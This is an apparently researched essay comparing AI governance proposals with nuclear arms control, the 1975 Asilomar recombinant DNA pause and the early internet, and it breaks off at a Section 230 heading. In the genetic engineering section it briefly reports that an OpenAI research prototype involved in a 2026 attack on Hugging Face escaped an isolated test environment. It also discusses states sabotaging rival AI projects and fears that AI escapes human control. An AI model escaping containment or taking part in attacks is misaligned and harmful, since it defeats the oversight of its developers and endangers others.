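No president could offer to give up AI the way Truman could offer to give up the bomb, because companies own the leading systems. Before the United States could transfer them to an international body, it would have to pass something like the Atomic Energy Act for AI over the objections of a large industry. In 1946 there was hardly any nuclear industry to object, and Baruch still rewrote the plan in favour of private mining. Zaidi and Dafoe noted in 2021 that AI was already a major economic technology in use around the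 world.

Even if the US government took over its own AI companies, it could offer only part of the world's advanced AI for international ownership, since Chinese developers would still have theirs. But because both countries have advanced AI, they can make matching concessions, which the United States and the Soviet Union could not do in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. The closer the two countries are in capability, the less a deal looks like one side locking in its lead.

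The closest equivalent to uranium in AI is the advanced computer chip. Hatz finds several proposals to control chips the way governments control fissile material. The comparison is good in some respects, because developers need large numbers of chips to train the most capable systems, and governments can monitor bottlenecks in the supply chain.

But the 1946 plan also worked because almost nobody needed uranium for anything else, so a private uranium mine could be illegal in itself. Much of the economy runs on private data centres, so they can't be banned in the same way. An inspector who found one would have to ask what its owner was doing with it, which is the question Barnard and colleagues thought inspectors could not answer.

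An AI authority could get around this by banning computing clusters above a certain size unless the authority ran them. The limit would have to be well above ordinary commercial needs and well below what dangerous AI requires. It would fail if those two amounts overlapped, or if better methods let developers build dangerous AI with fewer chips. Chips designed not to run forbidden work might help, but they would have the same role as denatured fuel in 1946, and engineers should prove that they resist tampering before a treaty depends on them.

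## Nuclear technology from Atoms for Peace to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1953 to 1970

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) are the nuclear institutions that people most often want to copy for AI. Both came after the plan for international ownership had failed, but they belong to different stages. In 1953 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had the bomb, and many other countries wanted nuclear power. An American offer of help led to the IAEA. By 1965 France and China had also tested bombs, and the two superpowers, which could now destroy each other, were negotiating what became the NPT to stop the bomb spreading further. The United States was ahead when it proposed the agency, but the superpowers were closer to a balance when they negotiated the treaty, so proposals modelled on one may not suit the conditions of the other.

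### Atoms for Peace and the founding of the IAEA

In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower gave his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations. He proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and other fissile material to an international agency for use in medicine, farming and electricity generation. In a two-part study of the speech, Hatz and a co-author describe the resulting policy as a grand bargain, in which countries would accept international oversight and limits on weapons work in return for nuclear technology and expertise. The United States could offer this because it was well ahead in nuclear technology, and it hoped to strengthen its lead and contain Soviet influence.

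The IAEA opened in 1957. It was much weaker than the authority proposed in 1946, as the LessWrong forum post *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* points out. Countries kept their own mines and reactors, and inspectors checked what those countries agreed to show them. The IAEA was acceptable largely because it demanded so much less than the 1946 proposal. The American consultants of 1946 had rejected this kind of system, and nobody had solved the problems they raised.

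The bargain also helped to spread the means of making bombs. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at Longview Philanthropy, writes in Asterisk that nuclear trade, especially through Atoms for Peace, helped many countries towards plants that could make bomb fuel. From the 1950s a dozen countries seriously considered or pursued nuclear weapons, with Sweden, Canada and Australia among the first. Some would probably have built reactors without American help, so the policy isn't solely to blame. But Hatz and her co-author also find that the policy accelerated proliferation in some cases.

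### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that many more countries might soon have nuclear weapons. Serious negotiations on the Non-Proliferation Treaty began in Geneva in 1965. Governments signed the treaty in 1968, and it took effect in 1970.

The treaty separates the states that had already tested nuclear weapons from all the others. The states with weapons promised not to pass them on, and the others promised not to acquire any and to let the IAEA check their nuclear material. In exchange, the states without weapons kept the right to civil nuclear technology, with help in using it, and the states with weapons promised to negotiate "in good faith" towards disarmament, though with no deadline. According to Robichaud, the United States and the Soviet Union were still targeting each other with 57,000 nuclear weapons when the Cold War ended.

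Many of the countries that mattered most declined to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including France, China, Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa. Israel had secretly built a bomb in 1967. Robichaud compares the early treaty to a white picket fence, which marks a boundary without keeping anyone out.

Many countries accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty's unequal terms partly because of benefits that aren't in its text. The superpowers protected allies that gave up the bomb. A government could also gain from its neighbours' promises. The Treaty of Tlatelolco (1967), for instance, let countries in Latin America and the Caribbean assure one another that none of them was building a bomb, which spared them a costly arms race.

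An AI treaty that copied only the text of the NPT would leave out much of what made the NPT work. A country that agreed not to build advanced AI would presumably want protection from the countries that had it and cheap access to their products.

### How safeguards work, and how governments repaired them

Safeguards are the inspections and accounting used to check whether anyone has diverted nuclear material to weapons. A government first declares what material it has and where. Plant operators record all the material that enters and leaves. IAEA inspectors then count, weigh and sample the material and compare the results with the records. Seals and cameras monitor it between visits. If more is missing than measurement error can explain, the government has to account for it.

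Nuclear inspections work because a bomb requires a substantial amount of physical material. For plutonium, the IAEA uses a working figure of eight kilograms. Inspectors also know where to look most closely, since the dangerous material comes from a few kinds of plant.

Inspectors audit a list written by the government they are checking, which is an obvious weakness. In the 1990s the IAEA discovered that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium and that Iraq had a hidden weapons programme, which United Nations teams destroyed after the Gulf War of 1991. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and faster access. Robichaud counts 140 states that have accepted it. Even with perfect audits, a government could get very close to a bomb without breaking the rules, because the treaty allows countries to enrich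 uranium and reprocess fuel for peaceful purposes.

An earlier effort to strengthen the non-proliferation system followed India's 1974 test, which India called a peaceful nuclear explosion. Exporting countries listed the equipment and materials they would sell only under safeguards, and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their rules. Treaty membership grew from 46 to 91 countries by 1975. The United States renewed its promises to protect its allies, and the Soviet Union suppressed its own allies' nuclear ambitions. Since 1974 only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have acquired nuclear weapons, and South Africa later dismantled its six bombs.

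Robichaud concludes that people who want rules for AI shouldn't despair if the first ones are weak. But governments had time to strengthen the nuclear rules. India's test and Iraq's programme revealed the weaknesses without a nuclear attack on anyone, and an enrichment plant in 1991 still had to produce the same few materials as one in 1974. Weak rules for AI are a reasonable start only if the failures that reveal their weaknesses are survivable and the technology doesn't change faster than governments can respond.

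Robichaud also judged that the system had held up surprisingly well. In June 2025, after he wrote, Israel and the United States used military force to keep Iran, a member of the treaty, from getting the bomb. Harvard's Belfer Center lists Iran among several developments putting more strain on the treaty. Robichaud had already named the threat of force as one reason the system works, so the strikes don't refute him. But having to enforce a rule by bombing, even sometimes, is a serious drawback to copying it.

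### What had to exist before the treaty

The negotiators of the 1960s had three advantages. The IAEA already employed inspectors, so the treaty could assign them a job without creating a new organisation. Bomb fuel was a material inspectors could count. And both superpowers wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

AI has no such agency, and people disagree about whether it has an equivalent material to count. The usual candidate is the advanced chip. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects that nuclear technology depends on scarce raw materials, whereas people can copy a trained AI model indefinitely. Companies also have commercial reasons to make their models widely available. Chips are also harder to detect than nuclear material because they aren't radioactive, according to a 2024 study by Girish Sastry and colleagues that Hatz cites.

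Mauricio Baker (2023) is more hopeful. He studied how inspectors verified nuclear arms control and argues that verifying an AI treaty might be no harder than the problems they have already handled, if governments focus on hardware and develop the methods in advance.

Both sides could be right. Inspectors who track chips might notice someone preparing to train a very large model, but they could not recover a model that someone had stolen or published. Safeguards on chips would therefore be most useful before a dangerous model exists, and the model itself would need strict security afterwards.

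### What writers on AI borrow from 1953

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) adapts Eisenhower's offer most directly. Member countries would commit to regulating the most capable AI at home to prevent catastrophes, sharing its benefits widely, and keeping high-risk AI away from countries outside the agreement, partly through export controls on chips. A member that broke the rules could lose access to the hardware and software. O'Keefe argues that the United States and its allies can make that threat because they contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain.

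The offer, like Eisenhower's, depends on a technological lead. O'Keefe acknowledges that China is trying to build an independent chip industry. If it succeeds, expulsion will be a weaker threat, because countries could buy chips from China instead. He also says the plan works best if private companies do most AI development, since governments may be less willing to regulate their own projects.

O'Keefe recognises that sharing AI could repeat the problem that Atoms for Peace created, because a country could join a programme, collect chips and models, and then leave with them. A supplier can let another country use a model over the internet without handing it over, and can cut off access later, which is hard to do with a reactor once it is built. But the receiving country then stays dependent on the supplier. O'Keefe notes that some people in poorer countries already think the IAEA's sharing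 programmes fell short of their aims, so they may not accept this dependence.

Law and Ho (2024) draw on the IAEA's dual mandate to promote and control a technology. According to Hatz's review, they refer to the political situation around Eisenhower's speech, but they are among the scholars who oppose simply replicating an existing institution. One reason is that software is more widespread than nuclear material and changes faster. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, tries to avoid this problem by basing the whole system on computing power. Countries would first regulate AI at home, for example by requiring reports on how data centres are used, and an international agency would then harmonise and monitor these national rules.

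According to Hatz and her co-author, a more basic difficulty with repeating Eisenhower's bargain is that AI has no obvious equivalent of weapons-grade material. A bargain that trades peaceful use for restraint has to distinguish peaceful uses from military ones, and the nuclear negotiators could base that distinction on particular materials and plants.

Two proposals would draw a line for AI. Hatz and her co-author suggest "if-then commitments", under which developers may continue until tests reveal a dangerous capability that everyone has agreed on beforehand. This targets the danger itself, but it relies on tests that can find the capability, and they admit that verifying the safety of advanced AI is very difficult. In their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a cartel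 of leading states and companies that would make military AI visibly different from civilian AI by requiring military systems to have watermarks, separate hardware or particular safety protocols. That could help with arms control, but it would do nothing about a dangerous civilian system.

### What writers on AI borrow from 1968

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) describes an "NPT+" based on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It would let a few major powers keep advanced AI while preventing its spread to others. The major powers would agree on norms for using it and compensate everyone else, perhaps with access to AI services.

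They give several reasons why a nonproliferation agreement is easier to achieve than other international agreements. Major powers like it because it protects their position. Cheating also matters less, because the tenth country to get a weapon changes the balance of power much less than the first. And governments can check compliance by watching goods that cross borders, without inspecting everything inside a rival's laboratories.

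The paper finds no good precedent for anything stricter. It lists arms control treaties since the middle of the nineteenth century and finds no clear case in which major powers stopped developing a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The ban on biological weapons is not a clear exception, because the powers that signed it had nuclear weapons as a more effective substitute, and the Soviet Union violated the ban anyway.

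This makes NPT+ realistic but limits what it can do. The NPT did not stop the superpowers from building tens of thousands of weapons. Similarly, NPT+ would reduce the number of AI competitors but would not guarantee that the remaining ones slow down, so it would only partly address the fear that a leading laboratory will lose control of its AI.

Emery-Xu and colleagues recognise this, and say the answer depends partly on whether the reward for taking risks eventually levels off. It did with nuclear weapons, because once a country could retaliate after any attack, another warhead added little. The superpowers could then agree to cut their arsenals, but the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 still took nine years of intermittent negotiation, according to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It.

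AI may not level off in the same way. AI Frontiers argues that AI's strategic value increases by degrees, whereas a country either has the bomb or doesn't. If each improvement brings a further advantage, the leaders will keep taking risks to get it, and NPT+ will not be enough.

For that case, Emery-Xu and colleagues consider strict international inspection and also revive the 1946 idea of an international monopoly. A monopoly would need less invasive monitoring than inspection of every country, but countries might have to give up some sovereignty. They think it is too soon to say which option is most feasible. They can consistently draw on both 1946 and 1968 because their choice between the two depends on how AI turns out.

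### Whether rivals must be vulnerable to each other first

Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in the RAND study *Insights from nuclear history for AI governance*, argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after each superpower could do the other unacceptable damage and both wanted to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. As Hatz reports, they conclude from the Baruch Plan's failure that rivals won't see a plan for AI as fair if it locks in one country's lead. A similar agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what "AI stability" would mean and what they would gain from restraint.

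The dates fit this explanation, but they fit others too. Between 1946 and 1968 the Soviet Union also went from having no bomb to being one of the countries the treaty allowed to keep theirs. By 1968 France and China had tested bombs, and more countries seemed likely to follow. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that non-proliferation protects the strong, which suggests that even a superpower whose main rival could not destroy it would want to keep the bomb from others.

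The IAEA is a partial test of whether cooperation required mutual vulnerability, because the United States and the Soviet Union helped found it in 1957, when the United States was still far ahead in its ability to deliver nuclear weapons. They therefore did not need to be fully vulnerable to each other to create a modest joint institution. The Non-Proliferation Treaty involved greater commitments, and it is hard to imagine the Soviet government signing it without a bomb of its own. It is difficult to tell from one case whether the treaty also required mutual vulnerability.

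If two rivals only need to have the technology themselves to agree to keep dangerous AI from others, the United States and China may already meet that condition. If each must also be able to do the other unacceptable damage, whether they meet it depends on what kind of damage counts.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think rival states can already threaten each other's AI projects. They describe "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which any state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals would have reason to do so because the state might lose control of its AI, or might succeed and use it against them. Sabotage could range from covertly spoiling a training run to physically attacking the data centre.

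Although their proposal concerns superintelligence, they argue that states are already approaching a situation like nuclear deterrence. A government doesn't need superintelligence to sabotage a data centre, and a project to build superintelligence is vulnerable while it is still under way.

That answer is reasonable, but the vulnerability is less dependable than the nuclear kind. Nuclear deterrence works through retaliation, so it becomes more stable when each side hides its weapons well enough for some to survive an attack. Hiding or protecting an AI project weakens deterrence by sabotage, because that works by preventing the project from succeeding. Karl Mueller, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, lists both concealing and hardening facilities among the ways to avert such attacks.

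The rivals must also notice a bid for dominance in time, and may disagree about what counts as one. Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, even when they are wrong, and that victims may not know who carried out a covert attack. A country could therefore sabotage an ordinary project that it mistook for a bid for dominance, and the victim could then retaliate against the wrong country.

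Seth Baum and colleagues (2022), whose work Hatz also reviews, apply deterrence in nearly the opposite way. They suggest that states should threaten to retaliate against anyone who attacks essential AI infrastructure, so that rival AI powers can coexist fairly peacefully. If those threats worked, they would deter the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues rely on.

James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even artificial general intelligence, which would match people across most kinds of work, is unlikely to let one nuclear power disarm another. Nobody could realistically test such an attack beforehand, and the defender could use decoys and other ways of delivering its weapons. If he is right, the United States and China are already mutually vulnerable and will probably remain so as AI advances. Fearon worries more that AI will help individuals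 and small groups make weapons of mass destruction. Both governments have reason to fear that, which makes it the closest thing in AI to the shared interest behind the NPT.

In the scenario of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, delay superintelligence until 2040, publish all AI research and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. They also deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each could destroy the other's AI hardware. *AI 2040* thus proposes creating the vulnerability its plan needs by agreement, rather than assuming that it already exists.

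This reverses the order of events that Boudreaux and colleagues describe, in which vulnerability came before the treaty, so something else has to persuade the two governments to negotiate in 2029. The plan relies on a common danger, because an unrestrained race is expected to end in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. It is mainly a recommendation, not a prediction that governments will adopt it.

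The hardest part would be persuading the leading country to let its rivals catch up and to leave its own hardware open to attack. According to the paper, the winner of the race probably won't have much of a lead. A government that shares that view has less to lose by accepting the deal, but one that expects a large and lasting lead would be giving up roughly what the United States refused to give up in 1946.

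## Genetic engineering at Asilomar in 1975 and in the decade after

Governments made the nuclear agreements, but scientists acted first in genetic engineering. People who want AI developers to slow down therefore often cite the February 1975 meeting of biologists at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Fountain (2026), in *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause*, treats the meeting as the solution to a collective action problem, in which nobody wants to slow down unless everyone does.

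The biologists were worried about recombinant DNA. Scientists make it by using enzymes to cut DNA from different organisms and then joining the pieces. They then put it into a host, usually a bacterium, which copies the new DNA every time it divides.

According to *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Cernea Clark, 2025), only a handful of laboratories could do genetic engineering in 1975. No products made with it were on sale, and it was not known to have injured anyone. No law dealt with it specifically, and public grants paid for much of the research.

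### The 1974 letter

Scientists at a 1973 conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to consider the dangers of recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, gathered a small group in April 1974, and *Science* published their letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, that July. In it, Berg and ten colleagues promised to put off two types of experiment and urged scientists everywhere to join them. The first type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing viruses, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria.

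The signers were worried because the usual host was *E. coli*, a bacterium that commonly lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria. If an altered strain escaped, its new genes might spread widely. They admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile research might never happen.

They also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines. The scientists asked a government agency for help from the beginning, although people remember Asilomar as scientists governing themselves.

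Many scientists protested, but every laboratory observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The pause was easier to observe because it covered only two types of experiment and the letter called for an international meeting early the next year to discuss what to do next. It lasted about seven months.

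### What the Asilomar meeting decided

About 150 people attended the meeting on 24–27 February 1975. Most were scientists from the United States, but Cobb (2025), in *Money and murder*, also lists representatives of companies and government agencies, and 16 journalists. A few lawyers came too. Alex Capron, a participant, recalls in Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) that the lawyers warned the scientists to take the lead in being careful, or less well-informed and less sympathetic people would step in.

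The meeting was about accidents, and the organisers left out biosecurity, meaning measures against deliberate misuse of the technology. Governments were dealing with part of that problem separately. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) points out that the treaty banning biological weapons took effect a month later. But the Soviet Union violated the treaty, so leaving deliberate misuse to diplomacy did not solve the problem.

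The participants agreed that most experiments should resume under containment, with the strictness of the containment matched to the estimated risk. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels:

| Estimated risk | Type of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Scientists can assess the hazards accurately and expect them to be slight | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
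| Low | The new organism seems unlikely to be noticeably more harmful than the original | Staff access only, no sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, safety cabinets for work that makes a fine spray |
| Moderate | The new organism could well cause disease or disrupt an ecosystem | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs from drifting out, weakened host bacteria |
| High | The disruption or disease could be severe | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of waste and exhaust air, rigorously tested hosts |

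A few experiments were too dangerous even for the highest level of containment. Scientists were not to copy DNA from the most dangerous germs or DNA containing toxin genes, or to grow more than ten litres of any culture whose product might do harm.

The meeting's most useful technical idea was to use weakened hosts, bacteria bred so that they would die if they escaped into nature. Berg and colleagues expected such hosts to make the work safer by many orders of magnitude. The participants agreed to share them freely and insisted that anyone relying on a weakened host should test it first.

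Estimating the risks was harder. Berg and colleagues conceded that it would be "difficult and intuitive at first", so they wanted the rules to start strict and change as evidence came in.

### From laboratory rules to product rules, 1976 to 1986

In June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines that kept the principle of matching containment to risk. They applied to research at institutions that took NIH money for this kind of work, and an institution that broke them could lose its funding. Companies using their own money did not have to follow them. Congress considered bills to cover these companies but passed none, and the companies said they would comply voluntarily.

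That same summer, people outside science demanded a say. Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and the mayor feared a plague. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) recounts how the city appointed a review board of residents, including a nun, a nurse and an engineer. After months of hearings, the board allowed the research under safeguards much like those the scientists had proposed.

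Observer argues that Cambridge offers a better lesson for AI than Asilomar, and that clear rules attracted the city's many biotechnology companies. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) also finds that local regulation in the Boston area made the commercial industry possible rather than holding back research. The rules probably helped, but Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology would have attracted companies to Cambridge anyway. The case shows more clearly that ordinary residents could understand the evidence well enough to reach a sensible decision.

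The NIH began to relax its guidelines in the late 1970s. By the early 1980s, most experiments were exempt or needed only the lowest level of containment. *Scientific slop* (2026), an article on AI and genomics, counts this as a failure because scientists abandoned most of the restrictions within a decade as competition grew.

Competition may have led the NIH to relax the rules sooner, but relaxing them was also part of the original plan, and by then years of experiments had given little sign of the feared infections. A critic who claims the rules failed would have to show that the NIH relaxed them for experiments that were still dangerous.

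The lesson from the early 1980s, unlike that from 1975, is to start with strict rules and loosen them as experience accumulates. This worked in biology partly because the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* changed little, so a year of safe use was good evidence that the next year would be safe too. AI developers keep replacing their models with more capable ones, so a good safety record for one model is weaker evidence about its successor. Regulators who relaxed the rules because of that record could find them too weak for the next model.

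US regulators approved human insulin made by engineered bacteria in 1982, and by 1986 companies wanted to release engineered organisms on farmland. That year the White House published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which assigned these products to existing agencies. Medicines and food went to the Food and Drug Administration, plants and their pests to the Department of Agriculture, and microbes released into the environment, including those used as pesticides, to the Environmental Protection Agency. The framework was based on the view that regulators should judge a product by its risks rather than by how it was made.

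Someone who compares AI with biotechnology in 1986 will want medical regulators to check medical AI and financial regulators to check AI that makes loans. Those checks are sensible for AI products, but they would miss accidents that happen before there is a product. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that one of the OpenAI models involved in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was an internal research prototype that the company never meant to release. It escaped from an isolated test environment, which is much closer to the accident that biologists feared in 1975. AI needs both laboratory rules and product rules, although in biotechnology they belong to different stages.

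### The gene-edited babies of 2018

By 2018 gene editing had become much cheaper and easier. On 25 November that year, news broke that the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had edited the DNA of human embryos that became the first gene-edited babies. In *How Should Science Respond to CRISPR'd Babies?*, Greely (2019) described how distrust and outrage spread before anyone had independently confirmed the story.

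Scientists had tried to prevent this with the kind of public statement that had worked in 1974. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to edit embryos for pregnancy until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Their chairman was David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter and helped to organise Asilomar. Baltimore and Lovell-Badge recall in *The Value and Limits of Statements from the Scientific Community* that they learned of He's work when they arrived in Hong Kong for the second summit.

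One violation does not prove that the norm was useless, since nobody knows how many scientists it deterred. But a norm that nearly everyone follows is enough only if a single violation is tolerable. The norm also provided no way to punish He Jiankui, whom a Chinese court sent to prison. Greely wanted scientific leaders to add deterrence and disclosure to their statements.

The case is a warning about AI that many people can use or copy. It is less relevant to the most advanced AI, which only a few companies can build. For those companies, the problem is whether rivals will keep an agreement.

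### Whether Asilomar bred distrust

In a January 2025 essay for *Science*, excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, the historian J. Benjamin Hurlbut argues that Asilomar's main legacy was a model in which scientists win public trust by regulating themselves. He thinks this model may protect scientists' autonomy and make the public acquiesce for a while, but that it has ended up producing distrust.

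The claim about autonomy is well supported. The lawyers at the meeting told the scientists to regulate themselves before someone else did. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) similarly describes scientists publicly announcing their own restraint before outsiders could impose any.

The evidence for later distrust is thinner. The mayor of Cambridge was alarmed only a year after Asilomar, but he might have been just as alarmed if the scientists had never met. A more recent case is gain-of-function research, in which virologists alter a virus to study it, sometimes making it more dangerous. *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*, published in The New Atlantis, says the virologists ended up completely sidelined and argues that governing this research was never just a technical problem for specialists. That fits Hurlbut's account. But the Covid-19 pandemic had given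 people a more direct reason to worry about virus laboratories, so it is hard to say how much of the distrust goes back to 1975.

Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Michigan Public that it was appropriate for the 1975 meeting to put the experts in a room because so few people did the work. The safety procedures they agreed on influenced government rules, and *Biosecurity Assessments for Emerging Transdisciplinary Biotechnologies* (2024) reports that the NIH guidelines are still the benchmark for biosafety. But Imperiale now thinks researchers should not be the only people who decide how science proceeds. He and Hurlbut therefore disagree more about the 1975 meeting than about what to do now.

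Other critics complain instead that Asilomar disrupted research needlessly. Cernea Clark reports that the historian Luis Campos lists this view among the rival accounts of the meeting. Even Berg did not want to answer when asked whether he regretted raising the alarm, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025). *The Asilomar Conference*, a MIRI case study, separates whether the predictions were correct from whether they were reasonable given what people knew. A precaution against a danger that turns out to be small can still have been a good decision, especially if it delayed research by only seven months.

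### The 2025 anniversary meeting

*If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, reports that about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar in February 2025 to discuss the future of biotechnology. The organisers deliberately invited people whom the 1975 meeting had mostly left out, including social scientists, artists and younger researchers. They also put biological weapons on the agenda.

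AI was part of one of the five themes, but the participants mainly discussed its effects on biology. AI can speed up the analysis of genetic data and help researchers understand diseases, but it can also help people misuse that knowledge. According to Cernea Clark, the group talked about guardrails, benefits, and who should have access to the data. That discussion is useful for biosecurity, but AI companies cannot learn from it how to pause their own research.

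The meeting's more general lesson was about who should take part. Discussions focused more on creating an inclusive process than on drawing clear regulatory lines, and some participants were frustrated that they did not get further. The 1975 meeting was narrower, but it produced rules that laboratories could use right away. An AI meeting would have to balance inclusiveness with producing usable rules. Cambridge managed both by having experts explain the options and letting residents decide.

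### The 2017 AI principles and the 2026 letter

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, brought AI researchers to the conference centre at Asilomar where the 1975 meeting was held. They agreed on 23 principles. One was that teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Another was that there should be strict controls on AI that could rapidly improve itself. More than a thousand AI researchers eventually signed the principles.

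The principles had little in common with the 1974 letter beyond their connection to Asilomar. Nobody agreed to postpone a particular experiment, and no funding agency turned the principles into rules, so a laboratory could endorse all 23 without changing its work.

Employees of the leading AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 because they feared that AI systems would soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" that work. akrolsmir (2026), in a copy of the statement, counted 1,134 signers on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. The signers included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

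Both letters came from people close to the work who feared harm that had not yet happened, and both asked the US government for help. But the biologists in 1974 stopped their own experiments and asked others to do the same, while the AI employees did not yet ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signers he had talked to wanted the ability to slow down later, with someone independent checking that everyone did, but did not want a pause. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said in his comment on the statement that he would like laboratories to start designing such mechanisms before the government gets involved.

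El Español's *Moratorias a la ciencia* (2026) attributes the difference to who is speaking. Scientists and their national academy spoke at Asilomar, whereas the people now calling for AI to slow down are extremely rich businessmen. That description fits the chief executives who called for a slower pace in September, but many of the July signatories were researchers. A researcher at an AI company may understand the danger as well as Berg did, but she can't stop the company's experiments the way he could stop his own.

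### How far AI matches the conditions of 1974

The number of people involved is a smaller obstacle to a pause than it seems. More than a thousand employees signed the 2026 statement, but a pause on the most advanced AI would need the agreement of perhaps a dozen companies. The biologists also had only a few laboratories to persuade.

Commercial stakes are a much larger obstacle. Some existed in 1974, when Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who both signed the letter, applied for a patent on the technique. But no company depended on the paused experiments for income, and no customer was waiting for the results. AI companies already sell their systems widely, and each fears losing ground to the others. Their governments share this fear. Oh (2026) says in *Can the world really control AI before it's too late?* that the United States and China both oppose restrictions because neither trusts the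 other.

Public funding gave the NIH a simple way to enforce its guidelines, because a university that ignored them risked its grants. Private investors pay for most advanced AI, so a research agency cannot enforce rules on it in the same way. The US government does have other powers, and Nolan reports that in 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks and delayed the full release of an OpenAI model. The NIH guidelines covered experiments, whereas these measures controlled who could use a finished model and did not regulate the experiments that companies run before release.

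A recent success in biology suggests which of these differences matter most. In December 2024 scientists urged their colleagues never to create mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in every known living thing, because immune systems might not recognise them. So far researchers have held off, including some who had been working towards it. Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* credits five conditions:

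- The field agreed that nobody could contain the harm.
- No commercial money had gone into the dangerous capability.
- The community was small enough to coordinate.
- No government had staked its competitive position on getting there first.
- The pioneers were willing to give up their own work.

Mint suggests that the moratorium needed all five conditions, but the 1974 pause held without the first, agreement that the harm was uncontainable. The biologists disagreed about the danger and soon concluded that they could contain most of it. That condition may be necessary to abandon a technology for good, but not to pause it for a few months. AI clearly fails the conditions on money and on governments, and meets the one on size only if we count companies rather than researchers. AI's pioneers are divided, though some now say they would slow down if their rivals did.

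The timing was also unusually favourable in 1974, because biologists could already name the experiments that worried them and no industry yet had a reason to object. In 2017 AI researchers had less at stake commercially than they do now, but they could not point to a particular experiment to postpone. By 2026 they had a specific worry, AI that designs its own successors, but their companies had a great deal to lose by stopping. This is Collingridge's dilemma, in which the risks of a technology usually become clear only after it has become hard to control. Asilomar is one of the rare cases in which scientists knew enough to act while it was still easy to do so.

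AI companies could still agree to a pause as narrow as the one in 1974. They could put off one type of experiment, such as letting AI systems train their successors without human review, until a meeting on a fixed date. That would disrupt their work far less than a general halt. But unlike the biologists of 1974, they would have to let someone check that they had all stopped.

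## The internet in 1995 and after it became a mass medium

Nuclear weapons and genetic engineering are precedents for holding a technology back. Politicians who want fewer rules for AI prefer to compare it with the internet of the mid-1990s, when the US government chose to regulate a young industry lightly and American companies went on to dominate it.

### A government network opens to business

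By 1995 the internet was more than 25 years old, counting from the ARPANET, a Pentagon project that began in 1969 by linking four computers. In 1983 the ARPANET adopted the protocols that let separate networks exchange data. Mass commercial use began in 1995. That April the National Science Foundation (NSF), the government agency that funds much American research, shut down the backbone it had paid for, the main long-distance lines between networks, and private carriers took over the traffic.

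By 1995, browsers such as Mosaic and Netscape Navigator had just made the web usable for people without technical training. Amazon and Yahoo started in 1994 and eBay in 1995, according to TechnoLlama, a blog on internet law. Online commerce was still small, and many businesses and shoppers were wary of it because they did not know which laws applied. Brad Carson said in his March 2026 Senate testimony, *Learning From Section 230*, that only 16% of Americans had internet access in 1996 and that Google did not yet exist.

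### Section 230

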